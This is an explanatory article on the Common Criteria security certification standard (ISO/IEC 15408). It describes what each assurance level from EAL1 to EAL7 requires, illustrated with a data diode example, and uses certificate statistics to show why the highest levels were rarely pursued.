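# Common Criteria evaluation assurance levels and why the highest were rarely pursued

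## What is a Common Criteria certificate, and who asks for one?

The Common Criteria is an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems, printers and smart card chips. A vendor that wants a certificate writes down what its product protects and against which threats. A laboratory checks the product against that document, and a certification body, traditionally a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Many certificates carry an evaluation assurance level (EAL), from EAL1, the lowest, to EAL7, the highest. The level indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, though it is easy to mistake for a measure of how strong the product is.

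The standard grew out of older national ones. In the early 1980s the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, nicknamed the Orange Book after its cover, which sorted computer systems into classes with A1 at the top. Several European governments then wrote a joint scheme, ITSEC, and Canada wrote a third. According to Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the American and European criteria were merged so that vendors selling abroad could have one evaluation recognised in several countries. The Canadian criteria were part of the same merger. Version 2.0 came out in May 1998, and the next version, Common Criteria (1999), brought the text into line with the first ISO edition. The last major revision was in 2022. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the current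 edition of the standard's first part, mostly tidies terminology and corrects mistakes.

A government agency buying a firewall cannot practically take it apart to see whether it is any good. *SoK* (2026), which draws partly on Patel's work as an evaluator in an American laboratory, begins with this problem. Common Criteria (2022) splits it into two questions. The first is whether the security controls are sufficient, meaning that they would stop the threats if they worked as described. The second is whether they are correct, meaning that they do work as described. Many owners of valuable data lack the skill or the money to answer either question, and they would rather not take the developer's word for it.

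A certificate lets one evaluation serve many such buyers. More than thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), whose members accept each other's certificates up to a fixed level. According to the Common Criteria portal, the arrangement is meant to let customers buy a certified product without evaluating it again.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A company that wants its firewall certified must first decide what the laboratory will examine. This is called the target of evaluation, and it need not be the whole product. Examples in the Common Criteria text include a database application without its remote client software, and the cryptographic co-processor of a chip without the rest of the chip. Everything outside the target belongs to the "operational environment", which the laboratory does not evaluate.

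The vendor then writes the security target, the document on which the rest of the evaluation depends. It opens with the security problem, which covers the assets at stake, the threats to them, any rules the customer's organisation imposes, and the vendor's assumptions about the product's surroundings. A vendor might assume that administrators' consoles sit in a locked room, or that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network. Evaluators treat these assumptions as true without testing them, although they can object to one that is unrealistic for the type of product.

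The security target then divides the work of countering the threats between the product and its surroundings, and turns the product's share into requirements. Functional requirements describe what the product must do, such as identify each administrator before accepting a change to the firewall's rules. Assurance requirements describe what the vendor and the evaluators must do to justify confidence that the product behaves that way, such as supply a design description or run independent tests. Both kinds normally come from standard catalogues, so that readers can compare one security target with another.

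An EAL is a ready-made bundle of assurance requirements. The company can pick one of the seven or, as the CC Users Forum's *What is an Evaluation Assurance Level?* notes, specify a custom set. It can also add requirements to a level. The standard calls this augmentation, and a plus sign marks it, as in EAL4+. The plus sign doesn't show how much was added. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* lists Hewlett Packard Enterprise's server management controller at EAL4+ with a single addition, concerning how the company handles flaws that users report. It also lists a data diode from Sphyrna Security, a device that lets data cross between networks in one direction only, at EAL4+ with seven additions, including a more demanding vulnerability analysis.

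Vendors often start from a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for a class of products, written without any particular vendor's design in mind. The profile for web browsers, as Ferreira and colleagues describe it, includes requirements for the secure handling of cookies, the deletion of browsing data and the isolation of the process that draws web pages. European profiles name an assurance level, but the American scheme no longer uses levels. Under the American scheme, a product must match an approved profile exactly, with no requirements missing or added, and the profile specifies how the laboratory tests it.

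Once the vendor has drafted a security target, it hires and pays an accredited laboratory to evaluate the product. Critics say this arrangement tempts the laboratory to be lenient. The evaluators first check that the security target is complete and consistent. Then they examine the product and the vendor's evidence: design documents, its own test results, records identifying each build, and, in deeper evaluations, the source code.

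Patel describes how evaluators test a device. They unbox it and follow the vendor's instructions until it is in the evaluated configuration, the exact set of options the certificate will cover. Sometimes the instructions don't get them there, and they have to reset the device and start over. They then test the claims in the security target. If it lists twelve cipher suites, which are combinations of encryption methods that a device will accept, an evaluator tries the connections and counts how many work. In Patel's example, nine do. Much of the work is checking that the device refuses what it should. For instance, evaluators present a deliberately broken digital certificate and check that the device rejects it for the right reason. If a result doesn't match a claim, testing of that requirement stops, and if the security target is amended, it has to be reviewed again. Evaluators also search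 for vulnerabilities and attempt attacks, and the assurance requirements determine how much effort they put in.

The laboratory records its verdicts in an evaluation technical report and sends it to the certification body. In Canada that is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and in the United States it is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a programme of the National Security Agency. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), NIAP oversees the evaluations, validates that the results are correct and comply with its policies, and certifies the products that pass. The certification body publishes the certificate, the security target and a certification report that summarises the evaluation. The technical report stays private, so a buyer can read what the vendor claimed and an outline of what the laboratory did, but not the full record behind the verdicts.

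### What the certificate covers

A certificate states only that an accredited laboratory examined a specific version of the product, in a specific configuration, against the claims in its security target, and that a certification body reviewed the work. A certification report from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Market Central SecureSwitch® Fiber Optic Switch*, opens with a warning that it "applies only to the identified version and release of the product". Mariia Bakhtina, who studies certification at Masaryk University, told Zorz in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026) that "meets the criteria" means meeting the criteria the vendor claimed, within the scope defined in the security target.

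A hurried buyer is most likely to misjudge a certificate's scope. Public catalogues usually list products by their commercial names, although the evaluation may have covered only part of the product. Patel points out that a product can be certified without anyone examining its most-used features if the vendor drew the evaluation boundary around something else. A vendor can also move a security function into the environment. If the security target states that a company directory handles logins, then login is an assumption, and the laboratory has no reason to attack it. The Common Criteria text prescribes this treatment for third-party components that the laboratory lacks the evidence to evaluate. They go outside the boundary, and the security target records that they must work as intended. Each of these steps may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little for the laboratory to evaluate.

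A buyer can learn little from a certificate about the state of a product some years later. In a 2024 analysis by Bakhtina's group, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities matched to certified products, excluding smart cards, became public after the certification date. This figure is based on disclosure dates, so it does not show whether a more diligent laboratory would have found the flaws. When such a flaw becomes public, the vendor can repair the product or rewrite the security target to exclude the flaw, but either way the old result may no longer hold. The customer has to choose between installing the patch, which means leaving the certified version, and running software with a known vulnerability. Certification bodies have procedures for extending a certificate to minor updates, but these take longer than attackers need to exploit a flaw.

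For these reasons, the standard gives buyers three things to check. The security problem described in the security target has to match their own, their operating environment has to meet the target's conditions, and they have to install and run the product as the evaluated guidance directs. If any of these fails, they cannot rely on the assurance. The standard's introduction also warns that careless use "can result in meaningless evaluation results", and ISO/IEC kept that warning in the 2026 edition.

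Two products at EAL4+ show how much the meaning of a certificate depends on the security target. One is Market Central's SecureSwitch, a fibre-optic switch that connects a computer to one network at a time, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security certified in January 2025. According to NATO's catalogue entry for an earlier model, *SecureSwitch Fiber Optic A/B/C Switch Revision A*, when one path is open the others are closed, and no signal leaks between networks. The other product is Red Hat's Linux 7.1, a general-purpose operating system that reached EAL4+ under a protection profile for operating systems (Stump, *Paul Smith*, 2016). An operating system has to tell its users apart and protect their files from one another while running programs that its makers have never seen. The shared level means that evaluators asked for broadly the same kinds of evidence in both cases, but it doesn't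 show that the operating system is as hard to break as the switch, or that either could do the other's job.

### Where the demand comes from

The vendor usually orders the evaluation because important customers will not buy without a certificate, although in the standard's general model the owner of the assets orders it. Patel names government, defence and regulated industry as the main customers of this kind, and notes that a certificate determines what a company can sell and to whom.

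The American government is the clearest example. From January 2001, under a 2000 rule on systems that handle national security information, agencies had only to prefer evaluated products. In mid-2002 the preference became a requirement. In Route Fifty's *Uncle Sam gets tough on rule governing info assurance buys* (2002), Mary Ann Davidson, then chief security officer at the database company Oracle, recalled that the government had long asked for evaluations and then granted waivers, but said "they really mean it now."

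The rule's successor, Policy No. 11 of the Committee on National Security Systems, is still in force. The DoD Office of Inspector General explains that, under this policy, every commercial IT product an agency acquires for a national security system must comply with NIAP's requirements. A NIAP brochure (2023) names the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State among the buyers for which being on its list counts as approval. Other organisations may choose from the same list, but the policy does not require them to.

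Outside government, demand comes from industries where a regulator or a large customer wants independent evidence of security, as with chips for electronic passports. The requirement often reaches the vendor through a contract. The National Security Agency, on its page *Commercial Solutions for Classified Program (CSfC)*, recommended procurement wording under which agencies buy technologies that a Common Criteria laboratory has validated against a NIAP protection profile. Under the same wording, if a product has no certificate yet but a suitable profile exists, the buyer is to direct the vendor to have the product validated against it.

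## What does each level from EAL1 to EAL7 require?

In the standard, an assurance component is a single assurance requirement, such as a description of the product's interfaces. Common Criteria (2022) groups related components into families and grades them by how demanding they are. The family for functional specifications, for example, runs from grade 1 to grade 6. Each level includes at most one component from each family. The next level up replaces some of these with higher-graded ones and sometimes adds a family that the level below lacks.

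The standard requires a product to meet every component of a level to claim it, so one that met everything in EAL6 except the formal model could claim only EAL5 with additions. Some families of requirements belong to no level. One of them covers the handling of reported flaws, and vendors often add it separately because even EAL7 does not require it. It is the only addition in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's EAL4+.

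Common Criteria (2012), a revision of version 3.1 of the standard, has the same seven levels with the same names. The 2022 version moved the levels out of the volume that contains the components and into their own. It changed the levels little apart from the formal model that starts at EAL6, but it bars vendors from adding components to a level when they claim an exact match with a protection profile. Both versions are still in use. According to atsec (2023), a testing company, most new evaluations could not start under version 3.1 after June 2024, but those that claim an exact match with a profile can start until the end of 2026.

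The table below gives the grade each level requires in the main families, with a short note on what a new grade adds. ISO/IEC's draft of the 2026 edition assigns the same grades.

| Family | EAL1 | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional specification | 1: basic | 2: security-enforcing | 3: complete summary | 4: complete | 5: semiformal | 5 | 6: adds a formal specification |
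| Design | none | 1: basic | 2: architectural | 3: modular | 4: semiformal | 5: complete semiformal | 6: adds a formal high-level design |
| Source code | none | none | none | 1: available to evaluators | 1 | 2: complete mapping to the design | 2 |
| Internal structure | none | none | none | none | 2: well structured | 3: minimally complex | 3 |
| Security policy model | none | none | none | none | none | 1: formal | 1 |
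| Depth of testing | none | none | 1: basic design | 1 | 3: modules | 3 | 4: implementation |
| Development site | none | none | 1: security measures identified | 1 | 1 | 2: measures justified as sufficient | 2 |
| Life-cycle model | none | none | 1: developer's own | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2: measurable |
| Vulnerability analysis | 1: survey | 2: analysis | 2 | 3: focused | 4: methodical | 5: advanced methodical | 5 |

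The required grades skip a number in two places. Internal structure starts at grade 2, and depth of testing goes from grade 1 to grade 3. The skipped grade for internal structure, which appears in the contents list of ISO/IEC's 2022 edition, requires good structure in only a subset of the security code. No level requires it, but a vendor can add it to a lower level.

### From outside testing to source code

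A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, illustrates the requirements. Suppose a ministry wants to bring public weather data into a secret network without letting anything out. It buys a diode with two circuit boards joined by one optical fibre. The sending board, on the public side, has a light source, and the receiving board, on the secret side, has only a light sensor. The vendor claims that no information can travel from the receiving side to the sending side.

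EAL1 is officially named "functionally tested". It is designed so that a laboratory can evaluate a product cheaply and without the developer's help. The evaluators work from the product as customers receive it, its manuals, a basic description of its interfaces and a short security target. They test whether the product does what its specification describes, search public sources for known vulnerabilities, and try out any that might apply. The 2022 version of the standard lets the vendor list its security requirements without deriving them from threats. A list of corrections to the Common Criteria, last extended in October 2025, restricts this by requiring the vendor to trace each requirement to a threat or to a rule of the customer's organisation.

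EAL2, "structurally tested", is the lowest level that needs the developer's cooperation. The developer supplies a full security target, a basic design, and a description of the security architecture, which explains how the product prevents anyone from tampering with or bypassing its security functions. The developer also provides test results and shows that it tracks versions of the product and delivers them securely. The evaluators repeat a sample of the developer's tests, add their own, and use the design documents to look for vulnerabilities. According to the standard, this should take the developer no more effort than good commercial practice.

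At EAL2 the diode's vendor would provide a short description of the two boards and the fibre. It would also provide results from tests in which it sent traffic into the receiving side and found nothing on the sending side, and the evaluators would repeat some of those tests. The vendor would not have to provide circuit diagrams, so if the receiving board contained a part that could emit light, the evaluators would have to find it by testing the device or opening it up.

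EAL3, "methodically tested and checked", adds little about the product itself. The developer has to analyse whether its tests cover the interfaces in the specification, and also has to test against the design. The larger change is that the evaluation now covers the development site. The developer documents the physical, procedural and personnel measures that protect the design from theft and tampering, and describes its process for developing and maintaining the product. The evaluators should normally visit the sites, which may include those of subcontractors. They check only that the measures are in place at the time, and the vendor does not have to promise to keep them. The evaluators assume the same strength of attacker as at EAL2.

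EAL4, "methodically designed, tested and reviewed", is the first level that requires source code. The developer makes available the implementation of all the security functions, and the evaluators examine a subset of it. The developer also describes every interface completely, breaks the design down into modules, identifies its development tools and automates part of its version control. This material lets the evaluators look for flaws that would be very hard to find from outside. They also assume a somewhat stronger attacker than at lower levels.

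For the diode, the equivalent of source code is the circuit diagrams, the parts list and any firmware. The evaluators could check the receiving board part by part and confirm that nothing on it can send light into the fibre. EAL4 only requires them to examine a subset, but they might well check everything in a device this small. An operating system at the same level has millions of lines of code, so examining a subset gives a much less complete picture.

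### How evaluators score an attack

Evaluators measure an attacker's strength by attack potential. They score each attack they can think of by the effort it would take, adding up points for time, skill, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. The points below come from the general table in version 3.1 of the evaluators' manual.

Suppose a cheaper diode uses ordinary two-way optical parts, so each board has both a light source and a sensor, and relies on firmware to keep the receiving board's light source off. An attacker who has broken into a computer on the secret network wants to rewrite that firmware and send documents out. Finding and exploiting the flaw takes up to a month (4 points) and expert skill (6). The attacker also needs documents that the vendor shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3) and a few weeks of access to the computer next to the diode (4). The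 only equipment needed is an ordinary computer (0). The total is 17.

| Vulnerability analysis | Level | Attacker the product must resist | The product fails if an attack scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 | EAL1 | Basic | 9 or less |
| Grade 2 | EAL2, EAL3 | Basic | 9 or less |
| Grade 3 | EAL4 | Enhanced-Basic | 13 or less |
| Grade 4 | EAL5 | Moderate | 19 or less |
| Grade 5 | EAL6, EAL7 | High | 24 or less |

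The cheaper diode could still pass at EAL4 with this weakness, even if the evaluators knew about it, because an attack worth 17 points is beyond an Enhanced-Basic attacker. The same attack would make it fail at EAL5.

Scores can also fall after the evaluation. If somebody published a working tool for the attack, a reasonably skilled person (3) with the same access (4) could carry it out in a day (0) using public information (0) and an ordinary computer (0). The total would be 7 points, which fails at every level.

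The assumptions in the security target also limit which attacks are scored. If the vendor had assumed that every computer on the secret network was trustworthy, and the evaluators had accepted this, the attack would not have counted at any level. A high grade for vulnerability analysis therefore doesn't show that a product resists attacks that its assumptions rule out.

### Semiformal and formal evidence

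Below EAL5 the developer can write its specifications and design in ordinary prose. From EAL5 it has to write them in a semiformal style, which means a restricted notation whose symbols have defined meanings. For the diode, a simple example might be a table that lists the states "idle" and "transmitting" and gives the next state for every event that can occur in each. Missing cases are easier to see in such a table than in prose. A formal style uses a notation with a mathematical basis, so that someone can prove theorems about what it describes.

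EAL5 is "semiformally designed and tested". Besides using the new notation, the developer must structure the internals of the security functions well, follow coding standards, put its development tools under version control, and test individual modules. The evaluators check the structure and search methodically for vulnerabilities, now against a Moderate attacker. According to the standard, a product at this level was probably designed with EAL5 in mind. A vendor can describe old code in a new notation but may have to rewrite it to give it a good structure.

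At EAL6, "semiformally verified design and tested", the developer must build a formal model of the product's security and prove that the stated security properties hold in it. The developer must also arrange the security functions in layers, keep them as simple as possible, and map all of the code to the design. Lower levels require only a description of how the development sites are protected, but at EAL6 the developer must justify that the protection is sufficient. The evaluators test the product against an attacker with High attack potential, the strongest on the scale.

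The versions of the standard differ most on this formal model. Under version 3.1, a developer could model selected security policies, such as the rules for who may read which file, and leave out the rest of the product. The 2022 version requires a model of the entire security functionality, although its volume defining the levels kept the old wording about selected policies until the Common Criteria corrections replaced it. ISO/IEC's 2026 edition also requires the developer to provide the tools used for the model and the proofs, presumably so that evaluators can run the proofs themselves.

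ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025), a guidance note from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, acknowledges that modelling everything can be hard for complex products because of the effort that development, proof and evaluation take. The 2022 standard allows different parts of a product to have different assurance requirements, so that only some parts need the full model. ENISA found that suitable protection profiles for this were not yet available, so during the move from version 3.1 it lets developers model only the parts that are meaningful for assurance. For now, an EAL6 certificate from the EU's scheme may therefore rest on a partial model, even if the evaluation used the 2022 version.

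### The diode at EAL7

Data diodes are among the few products with an EAL7 certificate, and it is easy to see why. The whole security claim fits in one line:

for all runs *a* and *b*: in(*a*) = in(*b*) ⇒ out(*a*) = out(*b*)

For a run *a*, in(*a*) is everything that arrives from the sending network, and out(*a*) is everything the diode emits back toward it. The formula means that two runs with the same input from the sending network have the same output to it, whatever happens on the receiving side. Someone watching from the sending network therefore learns nothing about the secret network. Computer scientists call this property noninterference.

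To prove it, the developer first needs a model of the device. Let *s* be the state of the sending board and *r* the state of the receiving board. At each step the sending network supplies an input *i* and the receiving network supplies an input *j*, and the model has three rules:

- new *s* = *f*(*s*, *i*)
- new *r* = *g*(*r*, *s*, *j*)
- output to the sending network = *h*(*s*)

Neither *r* nor *j* appears in the first or third rule. Take two runs with the same initial *s* and the same inputs *i*. If *s* is the same in both runs after some number of steps, *f* makes it the same after one more step, so by induction it is always the same. The output depends only on *s*, so it is always the same too.

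The argument is short because the device is simple. The hard part is showing that the real device behaves like the model, and most of what EAL7 adds to EAL6 addresses this. EAL7, "formally verified design and tested", requires the developer to write a formal functional specification alongside the semiformal one, and a formal version of the high-level design. The developer must also test down to the implementation level and measure the quality of its development process with defined metrics. The evaluators repeat all of the developer's tests, rather than a sample as at lower levels. The assumed attacker is the same as at EAL6.

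The Common Criteria manual for evaluators gives fixed meanings to the verbs in these requirements. To prove something is to show a correspondence by formal analysis in the mathematical sense. To demonstrate it is to reach a conclusion by an analysis that is "less rigorous than a 'proof'". To justify it takes more rigour than to demonstrate it, because the developer has to explain every step of the reasoning. For the diode, the chain from the security claim to the finished box would look like this:

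| Connection | What the developer has to provide at EAL7 |
|---|---|
| From the claim in words to the formula | Argument |
| From the formula to the formal model | Proof |
| From the formal model to the functional specification | Proof for the formal version, semiformal demonstration for the semiformal one |
| From the functional specification to the high-level design | Proof, between the formal versions |
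| From the high-level design to the design of each module | Semiformal description and argument |
| From the modules to the circuit diagrams and firmware | Complete mapping, with a demonstration that the two correspond |
| From the diagrams and firmware to the box on the shelf | Tests, version control and secure delivery |

EAL7 requires formal proof only down to the high-level design, not down to the code. Below that level, the developer provides an argument that the evaluators check. Even the interface description need only be semiformal. The 2022 text called for a formal style there, but this was a mistake, according to the Common Criteria corrections.

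A proof also covers only what the model contains. If the diode's power consumption on the sending side changed with the traffic on the receiving side, an attacker might read information from those changes. The proof above would still be correct, because the model has no variable for power. A developer could add one, but nothing in the mathematics would show that it was missing, so the evaluators have to think of it when they search for vulnerabilities.

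The standard separates whether security functions work as specified from whether an attacker could corrupt or bypass them. The formal model, specifications and design address the first question, while the security architecture description and the rules on internal structure address the second. The requirement for the architecture description is the same at EAL7 as at EAL2, although in practice the description becomes more detailed as the design documents do. Even EAL7, the most mathematical level, therefore relies on a written explanation of why attackers cannot bypass the security functions.

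### A proof that reaches the code

The seL4 microkernel is an example of stronger proof. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware and keeps programs separate. In 2009 a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein completed a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what its specification allows. A computer program checks every step of the proof, so readers do not have to trust the team's reasoning. The work took many person-years.

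The proof works by refinement across three versions of the kernel, from an abstract specification of what it does, through a more detailed, executable version, to the C code. The team proved that each lower version can do only what the version above it permits. So any rule that holds for all behaviour under the specification, such as one program being unable to overwrite another's memory, also holds for the C code. In the terms of the diode's table, seL4 has a proof where EAL7 requires only a mapping and a demonstration.

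This proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that a few hundred lines of assembly code and the start-up code were correct, and that the hardware behaved as its manuals describe. Later work removed the compiler assumption for some processors by proving that the machine code matches the C code, but the hardware is still assumed to be correct. Researchers also proved that a correctly configured seL4 enforces integrity and confidentiality between programs, though the confidentiality proof does not cover information that leaks through timing.

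A vendor would need to do a good deal more work to turn seL4's proof into an EAL7 certificate. EAL7 also requires evidence about the development sites, the product's delivery and its life cycle. The developer's tests must all be repeated, and people who did not build the product must search for ways to attack it. A proof of the code provides none of this. But a product can pass EAL7 with a coding error that a proof like seL4's would have ruled out, if both the tests and the evaluators' reading of the code miss it.

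### Matching the level to the risk

Common Criteria describes the levels as a scale that balances assurance against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it. It also briefly explains when each level is suitable.

EAL1 is for use where some confidence in correct operation is necessary but "the threats to security are not viewed as serious". For example, it can support a claim that an organisation took due care with personal information. EAL2 is for low to moderate assurance when the complete development record is not readily available, as can happen with older systems. EAL3 is for moderate assurance and requires a thorough investigation but no substantial re-engineering.

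EAL4 is for a moderate to high level of assurance in ordinary commercial products, when developers or users are prepared to pay for some extra security engineering. According to the standard, it is the highest level "likely to be economically feasible to retrofit to an existing product line". EAL5 is for a high level of assurance in a development that is planned from the start, without unreasonable spending on specialist techniques. It probably does not cost much more than a rigorous commercial development, according to the standard.

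Below EAL6, the guidance is mostly about how much the developer can be expected to change. EAL6 is the first level to consider the value of the assets, and is for "high-risk situations where the value of the protected assets justifies the additional costs". EAL7 is for cases where the risk is extremely high or the assets are valuable enough to justify the higher cost, and either condition is enough.

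These passages don't explain how to calculate the value or the risk, and they set no threshold for either. A bank and an intelligence agency could both apply the standard correctly and reach different conclusions about the same product. The guidance is more definite about which products can reach EAL7, limiting practical use of the level to those with "tightly focused security functionality" that lends itself to extensive formal analysis. The ministry in the example could reasonably ask for EAL7 from the vendor of its diode but not from the vendor of the operating systems on its secret network, even though both products protect the same secrets.

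## How many products reached each level?

Few products are as simple as a data diode, and most certificates are below EAL7. jtsec, a testing laboratory in Granada, counts certificates with a script that reads the product list on the Common Criteria portal, adds products that appear only on the certification bodies' own websites, and takes each product's level from the documents. According to jtsec's *CC Statistics 2024*, certification bodies issued 382 certificates that year. There were 34 at EAL2, 61 at EAL4, 75 at EAL5, 49 at EAL6 and one at EAL7, plus 14 at EAL1 and EAL3 combined. The other 148 products met a protection profile and received no level.

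EAL5 was the most common level in 2024, and the upper levels together accounted for a third of all certificates, but nearly all of those upper-level certificates came from three countries. jtsec breaks down certificates by level for the five largest schemes, so the column for other schemes below is the total minus those five.

| Level | France, Netherlands, Germany | United States, Canada | All other schemes | Total |
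|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 to EAL3 | 10 | 2 | 36 | 48 |
| EAL4 | 50 | 0 | 11 | 61 |
| EAL5 | 71 | 0 | 4 | 75 |
| EAL6 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| EAL7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No level | 5 | 104 | 39 | 148 |
| Total | 186 | 106 | 90 | 382 |

France, the Netherlands and Germany issued 121 of the 125 certificates at the upper levels, including every one at EAL6 and EAL7. Other schemes issued the remaining four, all at EAL5.

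The table shows where vendors went for a certificate, which is often not their home country. Samsung received 27 certificates in 2024, but the Korean scheme issued 15 in all, so at least 12 of Samsung's came from abroad.

None of the 73 American certificates carried a level, because the American scheme certifies products against profiles that don't have one. Laboratories testing under these profiles don't determine which EAL a product could have reached, so the zeros for North America aren't evidence that its products would have failed at a higher level.

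A second dataset supports jtsec's totals. The research project sec-certs, which downloads certification documents and extracts data from them, held 6,788 certificates on 24 August 2026. jtsec's yearly figures up to the end of 2024 add up to 6,191. The difference is about 30 certificates a month over the following twenty months, close to the 2024 rate. However, both projects take most of their data from the Common Criteria portal, so an omission or labelling error there could easily appear in both.

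### Chips and smart cards against everything else

jtsec does not publish a table of levels by type of product, but its other figures make it fairly clear what most of the upper-level products are. The most widely used protection profile in 2024 was the one for security chips, with 80 products. It accounted for 43% of the European products certified under a profile. Another 24% used the profiles for electronic travel documents, for devices that create digital signatures (usually smart cards), and for trusted platform modules, the chips that store a computer's keys.

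In North America, the profile for network devices led at 42%, followed by printers and copiers, application software and disk encryption. In Asia and Australia, the profile for printers and copiers led at 41%. jtsec's *2019 Common Criteria Statistics Report* had already noted that network and office devices mainly correspond to the lower levels.

The five companies with the most certificates in 2024 were NXP, Samsung, STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Thales. Together they received 128, a third of the world total. All five make chips or smart cards, and buyers of these products in banking and government often ask for a high assurance level.

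Even EAL6 is routine in this market. The *Comparing certificates* page on sec-certs shows two chip certificates from the German scheme, dated 22 July and 1 August 2025, both at EAL6+. The July certificate's file name contains "V5", which suggests it was the fifth in a series for the same chip family.

Probably few firewalls, operating systems or databases reached EAL5 or higher in 2024, since chips and cards plausibly account for most of the 125 certificates at those levels. These figures don't include an exact count, which would require sorting the certificates one by one.

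### The shift away from EAL4

The distribution was once quite different. jtsec's *Common Criteria Certificate Statistics for 2018* covers every certificate since 1999, including expired ones, and EAL4 is the most common level, at 30%. The table compares those shares with jtsec's later ones, in per cent. The first two periods overlap.

| Level | 1999–2018 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 | 2024 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
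| EAL1 to EAL3 | 42 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| EAL4 | 30 | 18 | 21 | 16 |
| EAL5 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| EAL6 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| EAL7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| No level | 10 | 29 | 32 | 39 |

The number of certificates issued each year grew about tenfold in the 2000s, from 22 in 2000 to 224 in 2009. The reports from 2018 and 2019 don't break that decade down by level, but we can estimate the split by subtracting the 2015–2018 certificates from the 1999–2018 total. This leaves about 2,560 certificates from 1999 to 2014, half of them issued before 2010. About 35% are at EAL4, a little over a tenth at EAL5, and about 1% at EAL6. The estimate is rough because jtsec added the certification bodies' websites to its sources between the two reports.

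An independent count found a slightly higher share at EAL4. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, in *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, examined 1,971 certificates that were valid in the early 2010s and found close to 40% at EAL4+. The operating systems and databases they compared at EAL4 and EAL4+ included Windows 7, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, IBM's AIX, VMware's ESX and Oracle Database 11g, all ordinary commercial software of the kind EAL4 is intended for.

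Since then, certificates at EAL2 and EAL4 have become less common, while those at higher levels or without a level have become more common. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of certificates fell from 56 to 34 at EAL2 and from 73 to 61 at EAL4. It rose from 51 to 75 at EAL5, from 27 to 49 at EAL6, and from 135 to 148 for certificates without a level. EAL6 had the largest proportional increase. jtsec's shares imply about 80 EAL6 certificates in the twenty years to 2018, compared with 49 in 2024 alone.

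This more likely happened because chip makers moved up from EAL4 and EAL5 to EAL6 than because the number of chips grew. Chips' share of certificates has hardly changed. jtsec put chips and smart cards at 34% of all certificates in its 2019 report and 29% in its 2024 report, while sec-certs' *Common Criteria* page gives 32.8%.

### The products at EAL7

jtsec's percentages imply about nine EAL7 certificates up to the end of 2018, and it counted six more between 2020 and 2024. That makes about fifteen, or one certificate in 400. Certificates and catalogue records identify the following products.

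| Product | Maker | Scheme | Year | What the evaluation covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Link Data Diode 2.1 | Tenix Datagate | United States | 2005 | One-way network device |
| Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD2+ | Fox-IT | Netherlands | 2010 | One-way hardware |
| Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10 | Fox Crypto, part of Fox-IT | Netherlands | 2018, and again in 2023 or later | One-way hardware |
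| ProvenCore 1.0 | Prove & Run | France | 2019 | Small operating system |
| Arbit Data Diode 10 GbE 1.00 | Arbit Cyber Defence Systems | Germany | 2021, and again later | One-way hardware |

Four of the five are data diodes. Tenix's certificate, which sec-certs dates to 30 August 2005, is usually described as EAL7+. It came from the American scheme, which has since stopped using levels. sec-certs also lists the older Fox diode, certified in June 2010 with a security target labelled EAL7.

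TÜV Rheinland Nederland, then a Dutch certification body, certified the newer model at EAL7 with two additions. One was a summary in the security target of how the architecture protects the device, and the other covered the handling of reported flaws. TrustCB, another Dutch body, later certified the same model with the same additions. The only EAL7 certificate jtsec found for 2024 was Dutch, so it may be TrustCB's.

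Fox-IT's *Fox DataDiode Data Sheet* (2022) describes an optical connection with one transmitter and one receiver, almost exactly like the ministry's diode in the earlier example. Fox-IT sells the diode with proxy servers and other software, which customers need because most network protocols require replies and a diode cannot carry them. The certificate names only the hardware. That boundary is reasonable for the one-way claim, since an attacker who takes over a proxy server still has no light source for sending data back. It excludes other risks that might worry a customer, such as a malicious file sent through the diode in the permitted direction.

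The Danish company Arbit similarly limited what it had certified. BSI (2021), Germany's federal cybersecurity office, certified its diode at EAL7 with one addition, again for the handling of flaws. Arbit also sells a gateway that can filter content, but says the certification covers the diode hardware. The certificate was the first at EAL7+ under the German scheme, and Arbit says the project had to begin by working out how to test a product at that level, including its formal specification. The company has since announced that the diode passed a full recertification at the same level.

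ProvenCore is the only software product among the five. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI certified version 1.0 at plain EAL7 on 29 May 2019 (ANSSI, 2019). ProvenCore is a small operating system for ARM processors. It can run as a trusted execution environment, a protected area where a phone or other device handles sensitive work separately from its main operating system. Its maker, now called ProvenRun, says that no other operating system or trusted execution environment has reached EAL7, and that its closest certified rival on the mobile market had only EAL2+.

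An operating system is far more complicated than an optical fibre with a light source at one end, but a small one, like the seL4 kernel, can have a similarly narrow security function: keeping programs apart. Vendors of such kernels can still choose a level below EAL7. For example, BSI (2026) certified the L4Re Secure Separation Kernel, which serves much the same purpose and comes from the German company Kernkonzept, at EAL4+.

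Smart card developers came close to the top level in another way. In the late 2000s Nguyen, at the card maker Gemalto, announced that a commercial Java Card product had met all the specification and design requirements at their highest grade, with the help of the proof assistant Coq. The claim did not cover the standard's other requirements, such as those for testing and the life cycle. Such a product has some of the formal evidence that EAL7 requires, but it is counted at a lower level.

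The table accounts for only about five of jtsec's fifteen certificates, since jtsec's count does not include ProvenCore. Some of the rest may be repeat certifications of the same diodes, and others may be smart card components. Either way, there are probably fewer different products at EAL7 than certificates.

### How far to trust the counts

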